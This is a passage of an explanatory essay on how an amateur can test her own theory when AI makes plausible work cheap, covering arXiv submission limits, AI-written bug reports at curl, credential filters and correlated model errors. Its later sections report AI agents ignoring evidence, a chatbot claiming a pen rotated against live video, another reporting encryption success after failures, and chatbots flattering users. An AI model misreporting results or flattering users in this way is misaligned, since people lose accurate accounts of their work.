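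Her twenty supporters may never have spoken to one another, but their agreement is no evidence for the belief she wanted to test. She chose them because they already held it, so they would have approved of it whether it was true or false, which makes them what Goldman calls non-discriminating reflectors of her.

Some philosophers argue that expert advice is useless in subjects where people must rely on their own understanding to recognise an expert, because anyone able to recognise an expert doesn't need one. Nguyen disagrees because people with partial expertise can recognise someone who has more. For example, a student may notice that her supervisor keeps raising arguments that she hadn't thought of and, on reflection, finds better than her own. This works only if she can recognise a better argument, so it is least helpful to people whose understanding is most mistaken.

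Nguyen also considers whether people should listen to everyone instead of selecting advisers. In simulations he cites, this helped only when confident people tended to be right. He finds no easy solution for true islands.

Hanne could choose a cosmologist by position or published work before hearing that person's opinion, and decide in advance to take a negative answer seriously. Her false belief would then not influence who judged it.

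### More papers for the same number of readers

Even a well-chosen expert has to be willing to read the work. AI has greatly reduced the effort of producing plausible work, but it has reduced the effort of checking it by less. In *AI in Science: Early Insights* (September 2026), Codreanu and colleagues surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain for Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. These scientists were describing their own ideas, so they probably have even less time for a stranger's.

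At arXiv, volunteer moderators screen papers before they appear. Boboris (2026) reports in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* that arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Staff and moderators also received almost 9,000 support tickets in September 2026. 闻乐 (2026) reported that submissions in arXiv's artificial intelligence category grew more than sixfold in two years, and that arXiv complained of very thin papers and of single studies split into several papers. Gault (2026) reported that moderators were struggling to keep up.

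There is some sign that papers in theoretical physics are getting worse as their number grows. Woit (2026), in *HEP-TH and AI*, counted 49% more submissions to arXiv's section for theoretical high-energy physics in August 2026 than a year earlier. After skimming them, he saw no evidence that the articles were getting better or more interesting, "rather the opposite". Woit is a long-standing critic of the field, and he wasn't judging the papers blind. Several physicists replied that AI had made numerical work and learning a new subject much easier, and one of them, Emil Martinec, half-joked that it makes mistakes ten times faster than he can.

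Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has accepted at most two submissions a month from each person, in every field. Rejected papers count toward the limit because moderators have still spent time on them. A 2024 rule also limits active submissions to three at once. Authors may use AI as a tool. Boboris describes the monthly limit as a stopgap while arXiv works out better practice. Jones (2026) reports in *How can research platforms deal with the ‘slop’ deluge?* that the monthly limit has sharpened the debate about protecting the scientific literature.

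The limit restricts how much people submit and doesn't test whether it is right. Someone with a single forty-page theory would not notice it. Hanne would be more affected by a rule change in January 2026, when arXiv stopped treating an academic email address as enough for a first submission, so most newcomers now need an endorsement from an established author in the field. arXiv asks endorsers to consider whether the work belongs there and doesn't expect them to verify it, so endorsement mainly screens who can submit.

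### What happened at curl

curl is a free program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. A small team maintains it, and used to pay rewards to people who reported security holes. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, wrote in January 2026 that fewer than 5% of the reports in 2025 had described a real vulnerability, compared with more than 15% in earlier years. Some described faults in code that didn't exist. AI had written many of the bad ones, and each took a volunteer's time to refute. The project stopped paying rewards at the end of the month.

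By April, Stenberg said he was getting less slop and many very good reports, but so many in total that they took up hours of his day. Better AI had reduced the slop but not his workload, since a report of a real security hole takes longer to deal with than an obviously false one.

This is one maintainer's account, and several things changed at about the same time, including the rewards and the AI models. Security reports are also easier to check than theories of dark energy. The sender can include a short program that triggers the fault, and an AI agent can run it before anyone submits the report, whereas Hanne's chatbot has no comparable test to run. As models improve, this check should remove many false reports.

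### What credentials cost as a filter

When gatekeepers can't read everything, they can save time by reading only papers by authors with a record in the field. Suppose moderators receive 1,000 papers and can read 600 properly. Established authors wrote 600 of the papers, of which 60% are sound, and newcomers wrote the other 400, of which 5% are sound.

| How moderators choose 600 papers | Sound papers by established authors | Sound papers by newcomers |
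|---|---|---|
| At random | 216 | 12 |
| Established authors only | 360 | 0 |

These figures are invented, but they show why the filter is tempting. With it, readers find 132 more sound papers for the same amount of reading. The filter misses 20 sound papers, about 5% of the total, all by newcomers, who gain nothing by being right because nobody finds out that they are.

Real amateurs would be among the 20. Brandon Yates, the composer, got his result into a physics journal without formal training. Liam Price's proof reached specialists through a mathematics undergraduate he already knew, and someone with the same proof but no such contact might have waited much longer. The filter also lets through mistakes by people with good credentials, as Hsu's paper on quantum theory showed.

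A quick test of the work itself would be fairer than relying on credentials. Mathematicians can ask a stranger for a proof that Lean accepts, and programmers can ask for an example that makes the program fail, so both can reject most bad work without considering who sent it. Speculative physics has no such test, so physicists have to rely more on credentials, and an outsider without them has few other ways to show that her work is sound.

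### Can a second AI judge the work?

An AI will read forty pages by anyone, but how useful its opinion is depends on what it is judging. For example, GPT-6 Astra's skill at physics calculations doesn't show that it can choose between research ideas.

Baig, Joren and Benton (August 2026) tested that kind of choice in *TASTE*. They gave AI models 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals and asked which in each pair was better. The best model matched the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for humans. The human estimate suggests that even people with relevant knowledge often disagree about such choices.

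A score of 60% on 92 pairs is about 55 matches. Coin flips would do at least that well about one time in 25, and the researchers were reporting the best of several models, so the result is weak evidence that any of the models had real judgement. In November, Sarah Wang reported a rerun with three newer models. Two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. The test covers one young field, and its labels are opinions that later results may overturn. Still, it provides no evidence that the models' rapid progress in mathematics has carried over to this kind of judgement.

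### Whether AI agents accept a failed test

An AI agent could also run an experiment and report the result, but this would help an amateur only if the agent took the result into account when drawing conclusions. Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* describes a test of this by a team including the materials scientists N. M. Anoop Krishnan and Kevin Jablonka. Their agents worked on laboratory problems, such as identifying the chemicals in an unknown solution. The agents could order experiments, some simulated and some on real equipment, and then had to draw conclusions.

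The researchers annotated every step of 619 attempts. The agents ignored evidence at least once in 68% of them and made claims without any support in 53%. They used contradictory evidence to change their output only 26% of the time.

Ignoring one piece of evidence in a long task doesn't always lead to a wrong answer, so the 68% is not a failure rate. The team also tested only three underlying models, none of which reasons before answering. The best current agents use models that do, so they may perform considerably better.

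In a simpler case from the same article, a YouTuber asked ChatGPT what would happen if he held a pen horizontally in both hands and let go with one. It predicted that the free end would drop. He then showed it live video of himself easily holding the pen level, and it replied, "I saw the pen rotate exactly as expected." Allan Brooks's chatbot similarly reported success with encryption after its programs had failed. An amateur who asks an agent to run a test should therefore look at the raw result as well as the agent's summary.

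### How independent is another model?

Goldman's formula applies to chatbots as well as to Anna and Ben. Suppose, as before, that a chatbot approves 90% of true theories and 60% of false ones, so its approval raises confidence from 50% to 60%. Hanne then asks a second model. If its mistakes are independent of the first model's, its answers are just as informative. But suppose it makes most of the same mistakes, and approves 95% of the true theories and 90% of the false ones that the first model approved.

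| Second model's answer | Confidence if its errors are independent | Confidence if it shares most errors |
|---|---|---|
| Approves | 69% | 61% |
| Rejects | 27% | 43% |

If the models share most of their errors, approval from a second AI adds one percentage point, while a rejection subtracts seventeen. An amateur should therefore use a second AI to find objections and give little weight to its approval.

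Real models share errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Errors were highly correlated among the more accurate models, even those built by different companies. Companies train their models on much of the same text and often use similar methods, so a mistake that is common in that text, or a style of answer that people everywhere reward, can end up in all of them.

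A fresh session with the same model removes the influence of the earlier conversation. It doesn't contain the weeks of agreement with Hanne or the previous answers that could bias new ones. Gemini probably helped Brooks for this reason. A different company's model also removes any faults peculiar to the first model.

Neither removes a mistake that Hanne carries over herself. If she pastes in all forty pages, the new model gets the same false premise and thirty-nine pages that assume it. She would do better to ask about the premise alone, for example whether energy that light loses in an expanding universe has to go anywhere. AI review also misses errors in finished work, as it did with Hsu's paper and many of the Erdős answers.

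### Making a check where none exists

An amateur can also create a check by writing down a prediction, and what result would count against it, before looking at the evidence. Kaplan and Irvin (2015) examined 55 large trials of treatments and supplements for heart disease. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit. Of the 25 published later, when researchers had to register their main outcome in advance, only 2 did. Other things may have changed between the two periods, but this is good evidence that people find more successes when they can choose how to define success after seeing the results.

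If Hanne had worked out in the first week how fast dark energy should weaken, the news in the second week would have counted against her.

Hanne can also look for the smallest test that her idea could fail. Camuffo and colleagues (2020) ran an experiment with 116 Italian start-ups. All received business training, but half also learned to state their assumptions as hypotheses and test them rigorously. Those companies performed better and were more likely to switch to a different idea. But they had instructors to help them and customers who could say no. Hanne's smallest test is to check whether light has lost as much energy as dark energy has gained. That takes one division, but she would have to want to know the answer. No experiment seems to have shown that amateurs choose such tests by themselves.

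Asking an AI neutrally is even easier. Instead of "Here is my theory, what do you think?", Hanne could write that a journal has received this paper, and ask which step is most likely to be wrong and what calculation would show it. The evidence for hiding authorship is indirect. In Naveed and Fain's tests, an ordinary chatbot gave more favourable feedback when the user said she really liked the work, so leaving that out should remove some of the flattery. No one has tested whether amateurs find more of their errors this way.

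Asking a chatbot to find errors can also make it criticise sound work. Hanne could test for this by sending the same request with a page from a physics textbook, then with the same page after changing a sign in one equation. If the chatbot criticises both pages equally, its criticism of her theory is little evidence that the theory is wrong. If it accepts the original and finds the changed sign, she has some reason to take its criticism seriously, at least about errors of that kind.

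Finally, she can imagine that the project has failed and write down why. Gary Klein, the psychologist who studied fire commanders, calls this a premortem. Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) had 178 people evaluate a plan for dealing with a flu epidemic. Those who did a premortem lost more confidence in the plan than those who used other methods, such as listing its pros and cons. The experiment measured confidence, so it doesn't show whether they found the plan's real weaknesses.

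An amateur can list only the failures she can imagine. Hanne might write that new data had contradicted her or that her algebra was wrong, but she would probably leave out the conservation of energy, because she has never doubted it. She could instead list every assumption on her first page, including those that seem too obvious to question, and ask a physicist or a fresh chatbot about each one separately.
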